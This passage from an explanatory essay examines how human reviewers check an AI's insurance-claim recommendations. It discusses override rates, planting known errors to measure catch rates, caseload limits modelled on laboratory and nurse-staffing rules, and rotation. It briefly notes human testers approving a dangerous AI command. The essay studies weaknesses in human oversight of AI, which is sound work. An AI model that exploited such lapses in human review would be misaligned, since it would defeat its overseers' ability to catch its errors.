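| Overrides a day | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Errors she misses a day | 4 | 1.3 | 8 |
| Catches out of 20 planted errors | 12 | 12 | 4 |

The override rate is the same in both cases, even though customers are three times better off in one and twice as badly off in the other. Requiring a minimum rate would make matters worse. If the AI had improved and her manager still wanted six overrides a day, she would have to reject about four correct recommendations to reach the target.

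### Planting known errors

The last row of the table shows how to tell the two cases apart. The company takes old claims whose correct outcome it knows, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and mixes them with the day's files. It removes them before they can affect a customer. Because the company knows how many errors it planted, it can measure *c* directly and estimate the AI's error rate as *o*/*c*.

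Planting one error per reviewer each working day gives about 20 a month. If the company treats eight or fewer catches as a warning, it has about a 6% chance of wrongly suspecting a reviewer who still catches 60% of planted errors, and about a 1% chance of overlooking one who catches only 20%. Smaller declines take longer to detect. The company needs about 67 planted errors to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 60% to 45%, which would take more than three months for one reviewer but only seven working days for a team of ten. Measuring the team is therefore faster, and if a higher caseload is causing the decline, the whole team should be getting worse.

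At airports, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on these tests as a precedent for planting errors in the output of AI agents.

The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. If the company plants payments with an extra zero while the AI actually misreads policy clauses, reviewers will look better than they are. Planting errors can also change how people search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who meets more errors may therefore pay more attention. That would help customers, but her measured catch rate would not show how well she reviews without planted errors.

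Planted errors could also give reviewers more reason to disagree with the AI. In the earlier model of blame, a reviewer's expected blame for accepting a wrong recommendation could be as low as 0.5, too little to justify the effort of an override. If one in five wrong recommendations is planted and the company is certain to check those, her expected blame rises to 2.4. With *R* at 10 and the effort of an override at 1, she would then override once she was about 89% sure that the AI was wrong, which is still a high threshold.

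Most of the effort in running the test goes into preparing realistic files and keeping them out of customers' accounts. If pay depended on the results, reviewers would warn one another about suspicious files and the test would lose its value. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. Retraining is the wrong remedy if a whole team starts missing errors after its caseload rises.

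### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

Reviewers can also write down their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people stay too close to a suggested answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two similar ones in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. The three designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with explaining its advice. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

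If a proper judgement takes 20 minutes, doing this for every claim in a batch of 200 would take about 67 hours. A reviewer given only two minutes per claim could type "pay" on every one and wait for the recommendation.

Having reviewers judge files before they see the AI's recommendation is more practical for a random sample, where it also helps measure the recommendation's influence. Suppose reviewers disagree with the AI on 8% of files when they judge first, but override it on only 1% of similar files when they see its recommendation first. If they had the same amount of time for both, the difference of seven percentage points shows how strongly the recommendation influences them. The company can learn this without knowing who was right, but it would need an independent expert to find out whether the influence made decisions better or worse.

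### A limit on caseload

Mitchell and colleagues propose removing productivity targets that discourage careful review, but they do not propose a maximum caseload. A maximum would more directly stop expectations from ratcheting up, because no one could raise the office's norm by closing more files than the limit allows.

US rules for medical laboratories contain such a limit. Technicians who examine slides of cervical cells for signs of cancer may look at no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, which leaves an average of at least 4.8 minutes each. Congress tightened the law on laboratories in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked technicians were missing cancers. To keep the maximum from becoming the expected pace, the rules forbid laboratories to use it as a performance target. Supervisors also set a personal limit for each technician based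 on accuracy, and reassess it every six months. To check accuracy, laboratories re-examine at least a tenth of the cases that technicians found normal.

Automation has since raised the number of slides the limit allows. Some imaging systems pick out the parts of a slide that a technician should look at, and a slide counts as half if the technician looks only at those parts. A technician could then examine 200 slides in eight hours, spending 2 minutes and 24 seconds on each, the same pace as the claims reviewer. This may be safe, because the machine has searched the rest of the slide, but it shows that a legal maximum can allow twice the pace once people rely on automation.

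Research on nurses gives some reason to think that staffing limits improve results. California limits how many patients a hospital may assign to each nurse. In *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (2010), Aiken and colleagues found that nurses there cared for about one patient fewer on average than nurses in two other states, and that hospitals where nurses had lighter workloads had fewer deaths. Other differences between the hospitals may explain some of this, and caring for patients is very different from checking an AI's recommendations.

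A minimum of ten minutes per file would limit each reviewer in the caseload model to 42 files a day. The insurance company would then need 48 reviewers for its 2,000 daily files instead of ten. Using the earlier cost figures, reviewing a file would cost about $9.50 instead of $2, which would add about 75 cents to the yearly cost of a policy. Applying the minimum only to refusals would cost less, because five of the ten reviewers could handle the 200 daily refusals while the others spent about 70 seconds on each payment.

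A regulator can check a caseload limit by dividing the number of files by the number of reviewers. But a reviewer within the limit could still approve files without reading them. Planting errors in some of the files would reveal whether this is happening.

### Rotation and regular work without AI

Rotation moves reviewers between tasks before their attention fades. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest alternating between versions of the same task with and without AI, and enforcing breaks. In *Rest is best* (2015), a laboratory study of sustained attention, Helton and Russell found that rest restored performance better than switching tasks did. A company that moves tired reviewers from claims to customer complaints without a break may therefore gain little. Rotation would also have been little help to most of Anthropic's paid testers, who approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

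Regular work without AI is meant to preserve the skills of people who review AI decisions, but there is little direct evidence that it does. The strongest argument for it comes from other jobs in which people must be ready to take over from a machine. The US aviation regulator, for example, has encouraged airlines since 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often.

If the claims reviewer spends one practice day a month working at her old pace of 20 files a day, her monthly output falls by only 4.5%, from 4,000 files to 3,820. But if her manager still expects 4,000, she has to close more than 209 files on each of the other 19 days instead of 200, which would make those reviews slightly worse.

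### Checks that change what the office expects

Most of these measures, including breaks, rotation and practice, help an individual reviewer but don't lower the number of files that her colleagues and managers consider normal. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, planted errors and audits do not depend on the reviewer's judgement in the moment, so they keep working when she is tired. This gives them an advantage over training people to notice their own inattention or asking them on screen what evidence would change their minds, because a reviewer with two minutes per file has little attention to spare for such questions. The AI Act's awareness requirement has the same weakness.

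A caseload limit changes how much work reviewers are expected to do. Like the nights off at Boston Consulting Group, it applies to everyone, so nobody looks slow for keeping to it. Leaving the amount of work completed out of performance reviews would also help. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person who reviews an AI's output should not benefit from its approval.

Testing reviewers with planted errors could change expectations if managers saw each team's catch rate next to its output. In the caseload model, reviewers who close 200 files a day catch about 19% of errors, while those who close 42 catch about 63%. A manager who sees only the output will prefer the faster team, but with the catch rate on the same screen, the manager can also see that the slower team catches more errors.

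Lawmakers could combine the two approaches, as the laboratory rules do, by tying a company's permitted caseload to how many errors its reviewers catch. A regulator could supply the test files so the company could not make them too easy. Much would depend on enforcement, as right-to-disconnect laws have shown. But a company whose reviewers missed most of the errors would have to lower their caseload or tell its customers that the AI was making the decisions.
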